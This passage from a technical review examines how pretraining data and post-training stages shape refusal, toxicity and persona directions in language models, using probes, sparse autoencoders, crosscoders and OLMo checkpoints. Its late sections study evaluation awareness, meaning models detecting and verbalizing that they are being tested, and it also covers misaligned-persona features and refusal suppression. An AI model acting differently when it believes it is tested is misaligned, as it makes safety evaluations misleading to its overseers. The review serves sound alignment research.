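The best-documented case is an informal check of Pythia 12B that a participant reported in the same discussion. The model was trained on the Pile, a public text collection assembled in 2020. Given a plain prompt with a user's turn and the start of an assistant's reply, it refused 13% of harmful requests and often produced nonsense. If the check used the same 100 requests as the post, the 95% interval is about 8% to 21%, well below the 48% average of the post's three base models.

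Adding Vicuna's system prompt, which describes a helpful and polite AI assistant, raised Pythia's refusal rate to 100%. Many of these refusals were claims of incompetence, like those LLaMA 1 produced under steering. A commenter suggested that Pythia refuses because sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that" are very common on the internet. A model could learn from ordinary text how people decline requests, and a description of a polite assistant could make such a reply more likely.

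So a base model can refuse without any ChatGPT transcripts in its pretraining data. The check is weak evidence for anything beyond that. The participant gave no refusal rate for harmless requests, so Pythia may have been refusing regardless of the request, and no one extracted a direction from it. Pythia is also a weaker model than Gemma 2, so its lower refusal rate could be due to ability as much as data. Comparing models from different developers cannot separate these causes, since the models differ in size, architecture and training as well as in pretraining data.

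### Adding toxic text

Several groups have avoided this problem by training small models that differ only in their data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a fully open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of toxic text from the forum 4chan. They raised the toxic share from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, which increased the total training data from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice with different random seeds.

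Their hypothesis came from a toy model with fewer dimensions than concepts. They defined the entanglement of concept i, with a direction vᵢ of length 1, as

Eᵢ = maximum over j ≠ i of |vᵢ·vⱼ|

A concept's entanglement is the largest overlap between its direction and that of any other concept. Li and colleagues trained a toy model that had to fit 12 concepts into four dimensions, so the directions could not all be perpendicular. Even if they were spread as evenly as possible, entanglement would be about 0.43. When one group of concepts was rare in the training data, its entanglement was unusually high, and it fell toward the average of the others, about 0.8, as the researchers added examples. Steering along a highly entangled direction also changes unrelated concepts. Li and colleagues suspected that filtering out toxic text would make toxicity more entangled with other concepts.

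A linear probe was trained on each attention head of the Olmo models (16 per layer) to separate toxic from benign statements in ToxiGen, a labeled collection of 8,960 texts, using the activation at the last token. On average, the probes were more accurate in the model trained on 25% toxic data than in the one trained on none, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.67 to 1.18, presumably in percentage points. The model trained on toxic data also had more unusually accurate heads. Both models were tested on the same texts, so the wording of those texts cannot by itself explain the difference. However, more exposure to 4chan might have improved the encoding of slurs and forum vocabulary more than any general concept of toxicity.

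Filtering almost all toxic text out of the pretraining data lowered probe accuracy by only about a point on average, so toxicity remained nearly as easy to decode.

The effect on behavior was much larger. The table gives toxicity scores for text the models generated from ToxiGen prompts, from 0 to 100, where lower is better.

| Treatment | No toxic data | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
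| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |
| SFT | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 |

The model pretrained on toxic text was more toxic to begin with and easier to correct. However, strong steering raised its error in predicting ordinary text more than it raised the clean model's error. When more than 10% of the pretraining data was toxic, the steered models became more toxic again.

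Li and colleagues attribute the easier correction to a better internal representation of toxicity. But they probed only the 0% and 25% models, and steering worked best at 10%, so the study does not establish that probe accuracy predicts how well a model responds to correction. They steered each model with directions from its own activations, and no one applied a direction from these base models to their SFT or DPO versions, so it is unknown whether toxic data makes directions more likely to keep working after post-training.

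### Adding safety text

Other experiments add text about safety instead. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Three models were trained on only safe text for the first 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, then also on harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger and dialogues in which an assistant refuses. A fourth was trained on only safe text throughout. Some versions were also trained with a special marker inserted into harmful passages. All models then went through the same post-training.

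Linear probes on the last layer classified web passages as safe or unsafe, with GPT-4o-mini's ratings as the labels. The earlier the safety text began, the better the probes separated the passages, in both base and instruction-tuned models. The improvement was slight without the markers for harmful text and larger with them, which is unsurprising because predicting such a marker is close to the probe's task.

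Separability in a base model was a poor guide to its behavior. The probes worked best when safety text was included from the start of pretraining. With ordinary text generation, however, the models first trained on safety text after 20% or 60% of pretraining gave the fewest harmful completions, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe.

A model that started training on safety text earlier also trained on more of it in total, so the amount rather than the timing could explain the results. Sam and colleagues respond that more safety text did not consistently make models safer. That answers the concern for behavior, but the probes improved steadily with earlier starts, so either amount or timing could explain the probe results.

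The model trained only on safe text did poorly, which bears on the Gemma 2 objection because the model should have done well if filtering alone were enough to produce refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) similarly found that filtering out toxic or generally harmful text did not reliably stop models from trying to comply with harmful requests, although removing text about biological threats durably reduced a model's knowledge of them. The dialogues therefore seem the more likely source of refusals in modern base models. However, Sam and colleagues tested how base models complete harmful text, not whether they refuse a request in a dialogue.

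### Matched checkpoints that diverge

Pretraining data can also have effects that do not show until later. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of an OLMo-2-1B checkpoint that had been trained on about 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on a further 500 million tokens, about 1% of the earlier amount. The copies differed only in this additional text, which was ordinary web text, web text with a different filter, writing about norms and values, safety text, mathematics or synthetic educational material. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those replies.

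All six branches then received the same 100,000 SFT examples, including some refusals, followed by DPO on 60,000 answer pairs that did not target safety. After SFT, the web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety branch 88.2%. DPO then reduced refusals in both, and Lu and colleagues measured the loss in percentage points:

| Test set | Lost by web branch | Lost by safety branch | Difference |
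|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

The web branch ended with a refusal rate of about 57% and the safety branch with about 64%, averaged over three random seeds. A second refusal detector gave similar differences. The branches diverged again when the researchers replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on finding greatest common divisors. Both learned the arithmetic equally well, but the refusal rate fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 points in the safety branch. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, DPO also reduced refusal more in the web branch (25.3 points) than in the safety branch (10.5 points).

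Lu and colleagues found that the order of the text mattered when they gave two further branches the same safety text and filtered web text in opposite orders. The average loss over the three test sets was about 21 points when the safety text came last and 36 when it came first, so exposure alone does not explain the protection. Stock refusal phrases do not explain it either, since the text about norms and values contained more of them than the safety text and gave no consistent protection.

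It is uncertain how specific the effect is to safety text. After DPO, the branch trained on synthetic educational material refused about as often as the safety branch, with no statistically detectable difference (p = 0.59). The safety branch also refused more harmless requests, so its training preserved a general tendency to refuse. The models were also very weak. They scored about 25% on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test, which is no better than guessing.

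The effect shrank as the window became a smaller part of pretraining. Protection fell from 9.1 points when the model had trained on 49 billion tokens to 3.0 points at 504 billion and about 0.5 at 4 trillion. This amount of safety text would hardly affect a modern model, but midtraining is larger. Olmo 3's 100-billion-token midtraining mix equals about 1.7% of its 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens, more than the 1.02% that was the largest share Lu and colleagues tested, although its content is different.

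No probe is known to have revealed the difference between the branches beforehand. Lu and colleagues projected activations onto a refusal direction, following Arditi and colleagues, but this did not cleanly separate the web and safety branches. They do not state which checkpoint they tested, and they report no probes of the six branches before SFT. The missing probes matter because a harmfulness probe might have scored the same on both base models, and a researcher would then have wrongly concluded that they would respond alike to post-training. DPO changed the weights of the two branches by almost the same amount, so smaller weight changes do not explain why the safety branch kept its refusals.

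*DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did detect hidden training history, using a different kind of readout. The researchers fine-tuned some Qwen 1.5 models on 1,000 harmful examples before safety training and gave others only the safety training. Both kinds refused nearly all harmful requests. The researchers then translated intermediate activations into lists of the 20 most likely words and counted the words for harmful goals or methods. The models fine-tuned on harmful examples had more of these words, but the largest average gap was only about 0.1 words per list. Because the models differed in fine-tuning, this result does not show that a probe could detect differences in pretraining.

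### What a decisive experiment would need

A decisive experiment would combine elements that these studies have used separately. Researchers would pretrain four models on fully documented text, with the same number of tokens for each. The first would train on web text from before 2022 with no assistant dialogues. The second would train on the same text plus dialogues that include refusals, the third on the same text plus dialogues without refusals, and the fourth on the same text after safety filtering. Comparing the second and third models would separate the effect of refusals from the effect of learning the dialogue format.

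Each model would then receive identical post-training. Before and after it, the researchers would train harmfulness probes and extract refusal directions at matched token positions. They would also test whether adding the base model's refusal direction at several strengths makes the assistant trained from that model refuse. They would use the same controls as earlier studies, including text-only classifiers, random vectors of the same length and refusal rates on harmless requests.

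Pretrained models that start from different random weights develop unrelated coordinate systems, so a cosine near 0 between their refusal directions would mean little. It would be more useful to compare how well each base model's refusal direction transfers to its own assistant. Starting all the models from one partly trained checkpoint, as Lu and colleagues did, would keep the coordinates comparable, as long as the text used to train that checkpoint contained no assistant dialogues. Repeating the pretraining runs would show how much transfer varies by chance.

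If the base model's direction transferred equally well in all four cases, ordinary text would be enough to produce it. If it transferred only where the pretraining data contained refusals, the objection to the Qwen and Gemma results would be right, and what looked like reuse of general knowledge would be a continuation of safety training that began during pretraining. A small version of this experiment is feasible, since Li and colleagues trained each billion-parameter model in under 12 hours on 16 processors. But a model that small may be too weak to refuse coherently before post-training, and pretraining models of the 7 to 9 billion parameters used in most refusal studies would take far more compute.

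## Feature dictionaries shared by base and post-trained models

The studies so far start from a concept that a researcher chose and labeled, so they cannot reveal one that nobody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of thousands of features from a model's activations without labels, and researchers work out afterwards what each feature responds to. Applying the same dictionary to a base model and its post-trained model can therefore show which features changed, including some that nobody was looking for.

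### How a dictionary works

An autoencoder is a small neural network that converts its input into another form and then reconstructs the input from it. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, used a common sparse version called TopK. It turns an activation h into a list z of feature strengths, and z into an approximation ĥ of the original:

z = TopK(W_enc(h − b) + c)

ĥ = W_dec z + b

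The matrix W_enc computes one number for each feature, and TopK sets all but the k largest to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so ĥ is a weighted sum of k directions plus the constant vector b. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and the constants b and c to reduce the squared error |h − ĥ|². Because only a few features can be active at a time, each tends to specialize, for example in Python code. Galichin and colleagues used 65,536 features and allowed 100 to be active at any token.

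Researchers score a dictionary in two main ways. Unexplained variance is the squared error as a share of the activations' total variance. Recovered loss measures how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction ĥ replaces the activation h at one layer. The loss L is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token, and

recovered loss = (L_zero − L_dict) / (L_zero − L_model)

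Here L_model is the model's normal loss, L_dict is its loss when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the layer's activations, and L_zero is its loss when zeros replace them. If these are 1.7, 1.8 and 10.4, the recovered loss is 8.6/8.7, or 98.9%. Replacing a middle layer's activations with zeros makes the model's predictions very poor, so even a mediocre dictionary scores well above 90%. In this example, a drop of one percentage point in recovered loss lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 8%.

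### Base dictionaries on chat models

Training dictionaries takes a lot of compute, which is a practical reason to reuse them. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released dictionaries for every layer of the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, trained mainly on the base models.

Kissane and colleagues ran an early test in 2024 of whether feature dictionaries transfer from base to chat models. As Tsatsos summarizes it, a dictionary trained on the Mistral-7B base model recovered 98.85% of the chat model's loss, against 99.01% for one trained on the chat model itself. For Gemma v1 2B, however, the base dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. This can happen if post-training changes a model's activations enough, so success in one model family doesn't guarantee success in another.

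Galichin and colleagues tested three layers in each of six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Their base dictionaries reconstructed the chat models' activations on chat text 7% to 8% worse than the base models' activations on web text, apparently in percentage points of variance. Switching from web text to chat text in the base model accounted for about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only 2% to 3%. Most of the loss therefore comes from the change in text rather than from post-training.

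The Qwen2.5 dictionaries lost very little in any of the tests. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to conversations in Qwen's pretraining data. If they are right, the dictionaries transferred almost perfectly in part because the base model already resembled an assistant.

### Old features in new places

Good transfer might simply mean that post-training hardly changed the activations. To check, Galichin and colleagues ran base and chat models on the same web text and kept the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. They then computed two ratios:

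explained ratio = mean |h_chat − ĥ_chat|² / mean |h_chat − h_base|²

overlap = number of features active in both models / number active in either

The explained ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the base dictionary's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base model's own activation was. The overlap was between 0.1 and 0.5, which means the two models shared about 18 to 67 of their 100 active features at a given token. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift and conclude that post-training mainly changes when existing features are active.

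A dictionary trained on the base model has no entry for a feature that exists only in the chat model, so it could hardly have shown one. Anything new must appear as reconstruction error or as an unusual combination of old features. An explained ratio of 0.5 leaves an error half as large as the whole change, which is large enough to include new features. The overlap also lacks a baseline, because Galichin and colleagues computed it only on tokens where the activations diverged. TopK has a sharp cutoff, so features near it can switch on or off after a small change that has little to do with post-training.

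### Building refusal from base features

Galichin and colleagues ran a more specific test using refusal. They computed the refusal direction of the Gemma 2 2B chat model and tried to rebuild it as a sum of features from the base dictionary. They chose features that responded more to harmful than to harmless prompts, and did this twice, once with the chat model's activations and once with the base model's.

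With 64 features chosen in the chat model, the rebuilt direction had a cosine of 0.51 with the real one, and adding it made the chat model refuse about half of a set of harmless prompts. With 64 features chosen in the base model, the cosine was 0.34 and the chat model refused fewer than 5% of the prompts. Only five features appeared in both sets. The features chosen in the chat model also worked better in experiments that suppressed refusal. Galichin and colleagues infer that safety training repurposes existing concepts by making them respond to harmful requests.

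The cosine of 0.51 means that the rebuilt direction captures about 26% of the refusal direction's squared length. That is far more than the roughly 3% that 64 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would capture. But about 74% is missing from the sum, and that part could be new.

Galichin and colleagues also used different prompts for the two models. They read the chat model's activations at the last token of its template and the base model's at a line break after the bare instruction. Some features may therefore have been inactive in the base model only because its prompt contained no cue for a reply.

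A dictionary's features also depend on the text used to train it. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and Nanda (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two dictionaries on the activations of the Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat model, one on web text and one on real chatbot conversations. The two recovered similar shares of the loss on chat text (95.1% for the web dictionary and 96.2% for the chat dictionary), but the web dictionary needed more than 32 features to approximate the refusal direction as well as a single feature from the chat dictionary did. The web dictionary's closest feature to the refusal direction responded to words such as "bomb" wherever they appeared, while the chat dictionary had one that responded at the end of harmful requests.

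The researchers suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in web text for a dictionary of 32,768 features to include one for them. The absence of refusal features from a web-text dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks them. Galichin and colleagues trained their base dictionaries on web text, so some of the refusal direction they failed to reconstruct may be structure that the base model already had but the dictionaries never learned.

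Kissane, Krzyzanowski and Nanda also trained dictionaries on the Qwen base model. The one trained on conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than a dictionary trained on the chat model's own activations for web text, so the choice of text mattered more here than the choice of model. This fits the idea that the base model already had much of the structure, although Qwen 1.5 probably saw instruction data in pretraining. They trained only one dictionary for each condition, all on one very small model.

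Average scores can also hide a rare change. Suppose post-training adds a new vector that accounts for 20% of the activation's variance at the last template token of a harmful request, and that one token in 10,000 is such a token. Missing the vector entirely would raise a dictionary's unexplained variance by only 0.002 percentage points, while unimportant differences between web text and chat text could raise it by several points. A dictionary can therefore have a low reconstruction error even if post-training added a new mechanism that decides every refusal.

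Drift in reconstruction can also overstate damage to features. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), repeatedly training a Gemma model on generated text caused strong drift in reconstruction at deeper layers, but feature-level tests showed no equally strong or persistent damage. This training differs from chat tuning, but the result is another reason to test the features of interest directly.

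### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on two models together. At each token it takes the activations of both and computes one list of feature strengths f. Each feature j has a separate direction d_j in each model:

ĥ_base = Σ f_j d_j,base + b_base

ĥ_chat = Σ f_j d_j,chat + b_chat

If only the chat model uses a feature, the base direction can shrink to zero length. Researchers can therefore look for features introduced by post-training by comparing the lengths:

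Δ = ½ · (1 + (|d_chat| − |d_base|) / max(|d_chat|, |d_base|))

A value of 1 marks a feature that only the chat model seems to have, 0 marks one that only the base model seems to have, and 0.5 means equal lengths. Lindsey and colleagues introduced this method in 2024 and found features that seemed to exist in only one model.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many such features are artifacts of training. They trained crosscoders on layer 13 of the Gemma 2 2B base and chat models, using web text and conversations. The original method keeps the number of active features low by adding a penalty to the training objective, proportional to

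Σ f_j (|d_j,base| + |d_j,chat|)

This penalty can make a shared feature look new to the chat model in two ways. First, if a feature contributes less to the base model than to the chat model, keeping its base direction may add more to the penalty than it removes from the reconstruction error. Training then reduces that direction to zero, even though the concept is still present in the base model's activations. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

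The other artifact, latent decoupling, occurs when the dictionary splits a shared feature into a chat-only copy and a base-only copy. Suppose a concept is active with strength 2 in both models, and its direction has length 1 in each. One shared feature has a sparsity penalty of 2 · (1 + 1) = 4. The two separate copies have a total penalty of 2 · (0 + 1) + 2 · (1 + 0) = 4 and reconstruct the activations equally well. The training loss therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, and a researcher who looks only at the lengths would wrongly conclude that post-training added one concept and removed another.

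To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues measured how much of each supposedly new feature appears in the base model's activations. For each feature they found the multiplier β that best fits the feature's chat direction, scaled by its strength at each token, to the activations of a model. They then computed

ν = β_base / β_chat

If a feature is active at 100 tokens, and the base model's activations contain the same concept equally strongly at 80 of them, then ν is 0.8 and the feature is mostly already present in the base model. A value near 0 indicates a feature specific to the chat model. This ratio reveals shrinkage when computed on the reconstruction error and decoupling when computed on the reconstruction.

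The original method produced 3,176 chat-only features, and most failed these tests. The crosscoder also contained 109 pairs of features, one chat-only and one base-only, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9.

Minder and colleagues corrected the problem by replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features to an average of 100 per token. Splitting a concept into two features uses two of these places instead of one, so training favors a shared feature. BatchTopK also has no length penalty to shrink the base direction. Most of the chat-only features in the new crosscoder passed the tests, and comparing lengths became a reasonable way to identify features specific to the chat model.

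The correction introduces its own bias, because it favors a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, a total of 1.2, over a chat-only feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. It may therefore miss some features that post-training really added. Minder and colleagues tried a version that chose active features separately for each model. It found more chat-only features but also more split ones, and the number that passed the tests did not increase. The number of new features found therefore depends partly on the method, and a small number is weak evidence that post-training added little.

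### What only the chat model has

Many of the remaining chat-only features concern situations an assistant has to handle. One responds when the user states something false. Others respond to requests for a summary, to jokes, to missing information or to the length of the desired reply. A feature for personal questions had a maximum activation of 57.1 on "When were you scared?" and 15.7 on "When are people scared?".

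Several features concern refusal, and they have different triggers. One responds to requests for harmful instructions. Another responds to stereotypes, such as a user's remark about disliking French people, and stays at zero on a question about building a bomb. Joad and colleagues similarly found separate directions for different kinds of refusal, but here the dictionary separated them without labels.

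Minder and colleagues also tested whether the chat-only features affect behavior. They added features to the base model's activations at layer 13 and passed the result through the later layers of the chat model. They then compared the output with the chat model's normal predictions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. They tested the 3,176 features with the highest length scores in the BatchTopK crosscoder, split into two halves by score. Near the start of the reply, adding the higher-scoring half closed 50% of the gap between the unmodified base activations and the chat model, and adding the other half closed 6%.

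The full dictionary closed 78% of the gap near the start of a reply and 59% over whole replies. Over whole replies, the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder did not reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the reconstruction did. Much of what distinguishes the chat model therefore lies outside the dictionary, where no one has identified the features.

About 40% of the chat-only features respond mainly to template tokens. Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations at template tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. The resulting predictions were as close to the chat model's as those obtained with the more chat-specific half of the features, or slightly closer. This agrees with the evidence that part of the decision to refuse forms at template tokens.

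But the template is unfamiliar to the base model, so a chat-only feature at a template token may reflect an existing concept that post-training attached to that token. Running the crosscoder on dialogues with plain labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:", which a base model can follow, would help distinguish new concepts from existing ones that post-training attached to template tokens.

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a feature learned in post-training from an old one that now responds to different inputs. In about 60% of the 109 pairs of nearly parallel features from the original method, the two features were active mostly in different contexts. Both models seem to have the same direction but activate it on different text, which Galichin and colleagues would call drift. Applied separately, the two methods could describe the same change differently,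 one as a new feature and the other as an old feature active in new contexts.

Looking for the feature's direction in a separate dictionary trained on the base model does not settle the matter, because independently trained dictionaries differ too much. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that when dictionaries of 131,000 features were trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B, with only the random starting weights changed, just 30% of the features were shared between runs. A feature missing from one base dictionary might therefore appear in another. Comparing several dictionaries from the same base model would show how often a feature goes missing by chance.

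### Persona features and the meaning of "base"

Some features matter for safety because they represent a kind of character. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data, such as bad advice, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. According to Galichin and colleagues, OpenAI researchers traced this in *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025) to "misaligned persona" features that exist in base models and become stronger during the harmful fine-tuning. Galichin and colleagues also cite Chen and colleagues, who found that changes in a model's personality during fine-tuning occur along existing "persona vectors". They also cite Ward and colleagues, who found a direction in a base model for backtracking, or revising a line of reasoning, that reasoning training then strengthened.

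If the misaligned persona comes from pretraining, a few harmful examples could bring out a character the model learned from fiction and internet arguments, which would explain why narrow training has such broad effects. But a feature that exists before harmful fine-tuning may not come from pretraining. The model may already have been post-trained as an assistant, which could have created the feature or changed what it responds to.

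Some papers use "base" for a model that has already been post-trained. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary on the pooled activations of a "base" model and its later checkpoints, which keeps every feature's direction fixed and leaves room for new features. Their main starting model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which is already post-trained. Reinforcement learning on mathematics substantially changed only about ten features, and those it strengthened mostly concerned formatting, such as breaks between steps. Adding the strengthened features' directions to the starting model raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, close to the trained model's 17.5%. The share of correct answers in any format rose much less. The result supports the idea that training strengthens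 what a model already has, but it gives little evidence about what pretraining supplied.

To show that a persona feature came from pretraining, researchers would have to test the pretrained checkpoint, preferably one whose data contained no assistant dialogues. They would check that the feature responds to text by or about characters with that persona, and that steering along it changes how the model continues a story or an argument. They would then apply the same direction to the assistant, before and after the harmful fine-tuning, to see whether the feature contributes to the character that emerges.

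## Following a direction through the stages of post-training

The dictionary studies mostly compared a base model with a finished assistant. If a direction differs between the two, this comparison cannot show whether it changed during SFT, preference optimization or reinforcement learning. With the checkpoints of the Allen Institute's OLMo models, researchers can extract a direction in the same way after every stage and see when it appears or changes.

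### What a series of checkpoints can show

The OLMo 3 base models went through pretraining, midtraining and an extension to longer texts. The developers then trained several branches from them. The Instruct branch answers directly, and the Think branch writes out its reasoning first. Both went through SFT, DPO and RL, with a checkpoint after each stage.

Such checkpoints can show when a change appears. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes probes on OLMo 2 7B for information that the model had to recall from its prompt. Probe accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after SFT and changed little afterwards. The model's own recall failures fell from 194 in 400 to 58 at SFT, then to 49 and 48 at later stages. According to the paper, these results do not show which stage formed the representation, since SFT may have made existing information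 easier to decode. For refusal, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) reports a working refusal direction by the SFT stage in released OLMo 2 checkpoints, although the base model refused little.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports the error of truth probes trained on a million labeled examples, including probes of OLMo 3 7B during pretraining. The error was 0.286 after 10,000 steps of pretraining and 0.151 at the end of the first stage. It fell to 0.105 after the second stage, presumably midtraining, and was 0.111 in the released base model. Post-training lowered it again, regardless of the number of labels. The truth signal was therefore present early in pretraining and became easier to detect with further training, but lower probe error does not show that the model uses this signal differently when it answers.

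The main weakness of these comparisons is that consecutive stages differ in several ways at once. SFT, DPO and RL use different objectives and data, and each usually starts from the previous stage's weights. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often OLMo 3 7B checkpoints gave unsafe answers on two safety benchmarks.

| Checkpoint | Unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench (%) | Unsafe answers on AILuminate (%) |
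|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, after RL | 7.6 | 15.3 |

DPO raised the unsafe rate in both branches, so safety did not improve at every stage. The Think models were less safe than the Instruct models at the same stage, but their training data also differed, so the table cannot show that reasoning training was the cause.

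Consecutive checkpoints also share most of their training history, so they are poor substitutes for independent samples. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) therefore treats its results only as descriptions of each model's trajectory. A measure averaged over layers fell during base training of OLMo 3 but rose during base training of Apertus, another open model.

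Finding the cause of a change requires branches that differ in only one respect. Lu and colleagues gave all their branches the same SFT and DPO, so they could trace a small loss of general ability in the safety branch to the last stretch of pretraining. The released OLMo stages have no matched counterparts, so comparing them can show that a change happened during SFT, for example, but not whether the objective, the data or simply more training caused it.

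### Evaluation awareness across four checkpoints

The most detailed stage-by-stage study of a single direction is *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026). Evaluation awareness is a model's representation that it is being tested, which matters because a model that behaves differently when tested could make a safety evaluation misleading. The study covers six post-trained models and follows OLMo 3, at 7 and 32 billion parameters, from the base model through SFT and DPO to the final Think model.

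They used 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one framed it as ordinary use ("You are talking to a real user:") and the other as an evaluation ("You are talking to an AI evaluator:"). At each layer, they computed a direction by averaging the difference between the two prompts' last-token activations across the pairs. They then tested whether this direction separated 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, from 100 real user messages from WildChat. At the best layer, the AUC was above 0.7 in every model.

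This result needs caution because the best layer is the one that scored highest on the test prompts. At several layers of the OLMo models the AUC was below 0.5, so the direction tended to rank the prompts the wrong way round. The researchers acknowledge that MASK and WildChat also differ in topic, style and length, but argue that the matched pairs make it unlikely that the direction captured these features. However, a direction found with matched prompts can still respond to style when the test prompts are unmatched, and their control, a random direction, cannot detect this.

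The base models already separated the two sets of prompts. The AUC rose at SFT and then stayed roughly level. The directions also changed at SFT and then stayed nearly the same. At the best layer, those from the SFT, DPO and Think checkpoints had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with one another, or angles of less than 4°. The base model's direction had a cosine similarity with them of 0.72 in the 7B model (about 44°) and 0.83 in the 32B model (about 34°). Tsatsos found rotations of 17° to 35° for the harmfulness direction, but scaled the activations first, so the angles are not directly comparable.

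Heidari and colleagues conclude that post-training stabilizes a direction that the base model already has. By the earlier calculation for round clouds, a probe with an AUC of 0.80 would still reach about 0.73 if the direction rotated to a cosine of 0.72 with the original, and about 0.76 at a cosine of 0.83. The base model's direction should therefore keep much of its usefulness as a probe. But the researchers extracted a new direction from each checkpoint and did not test the base model's direction on the later ones.

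The agreement of 0.998 could also arise because DPO started from the SFT model and RL from the DPO model. If these stages barely changed the activations on such prompts, almost any direction would agree as closely. In Tsatsos's preliminary run, models that had only gone through RL had activations nearly identical to the base model's. Comparing directions for unrelated properties, such as the language of a prompt, would show whether the direction for evaluation awareness was unusually stable.

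Part of the gap between the base model and the others may come from the input, as in the refusal comparisons. Heidari and colleagues describe reading the last token after applying the chat template. That template was either missing from the base model's input or unlike the text that model was trained on.

### What the models say about being tested

The study also measured verbalization, how often a model's text shows awareness of being tested. Each checkpoint answered 1,000 MASK prompts three times, and GPT-5.4 scored the text from 0 (no awareness) to 3 (the model changes its answer because it thinks it is being tested). A second rubric used a scale from 0 to 100 and gave much less guidance. The table shows how many replies scored above zero.

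| Checkpoint | 0–3 rubric (%) | 0–100 rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 0.5 | 9.2 |
| 7B SFT | 3.7 | 66.8 |
| 7B DPO | 2.5 | 58.4 |
| 7B Think | 3.2 | 57.6 |
| 32B base | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| 32B SFT | 3.4 | 63.9 |
| 32B DPO | 3.8 | 56.7 |
| 32B Think | 6.1 | 59.8 |

The stricter rubric is more believable. The researchers read 80 replies from four reasoning models, all of which scored 0 on the strict rubric and at least 75 on the loose one. Only four of these replies explicitly mentioned an evaluation, and most of the others discussed an assigned role or the instructions. On both rubrics, the largest relative increase came at SFT. However, the base model answered directly while the reasoning models wrote out their reasoning, which gave them more text to comment on the task.

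According to Heidari and colleagues, Bharadwaj and Kirk found in another study of OLMo 3 that verbalized awareness was negligible in pretraining, rose with SFT, fell with DPO and rose again with RL. The 7B figures on the strict rubric show the same rise and fall.

The researchers then checked whether the model's responses mentioned being tested more often on prompts that the probe scored as more test-like. They used the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. Across layers, its absolute value peaked at no more than 0.05 in the base models and about 0.15 in the Think models. They conclude that post-training strengthened the internal signal more than its link to the model's responses.

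The data could hardly have shown a strong link, because so few replies scored above zero. If a fraction p of replies mention a test, and the probe ranks all of them above all the others, the Spearman correlation is still only

√3 · √(p(1 − p))

This maximum is 0.12 for the 7B base model (p = 0.005) and 0.30 for the 7B Think model (p = 0.032). The observed correlations are at most about half of what a perfect probe could reach, and part of their rise from base to Think may be due to more replies mentioning a test. They are not evidence of a strong link, since a random direction reached a correlation of 0.12 in the 7B Think model.

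Steering results followed a different pattern across the stages. Steering each checkpoint toward the test-like side of its own direction made it mention evaluation more often, even in the base models. In the 7B models, the strongest effect grew with each stage. In the 32B models, it was largest in the base model, fell at SFT and rose again in the Think model, so the abstract's claim that steering effects grow at every stage holds only for the 7B models. Even the 7B comparison is uncertain, because an appendix lists steering strengths of up to 2.4 for the Think model and only 1.0 for the other three. At both sizes, the layers most sensitive to steering were scattered in the base model and concentrated in a few places after SFT.

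### Weights that support harmful answers

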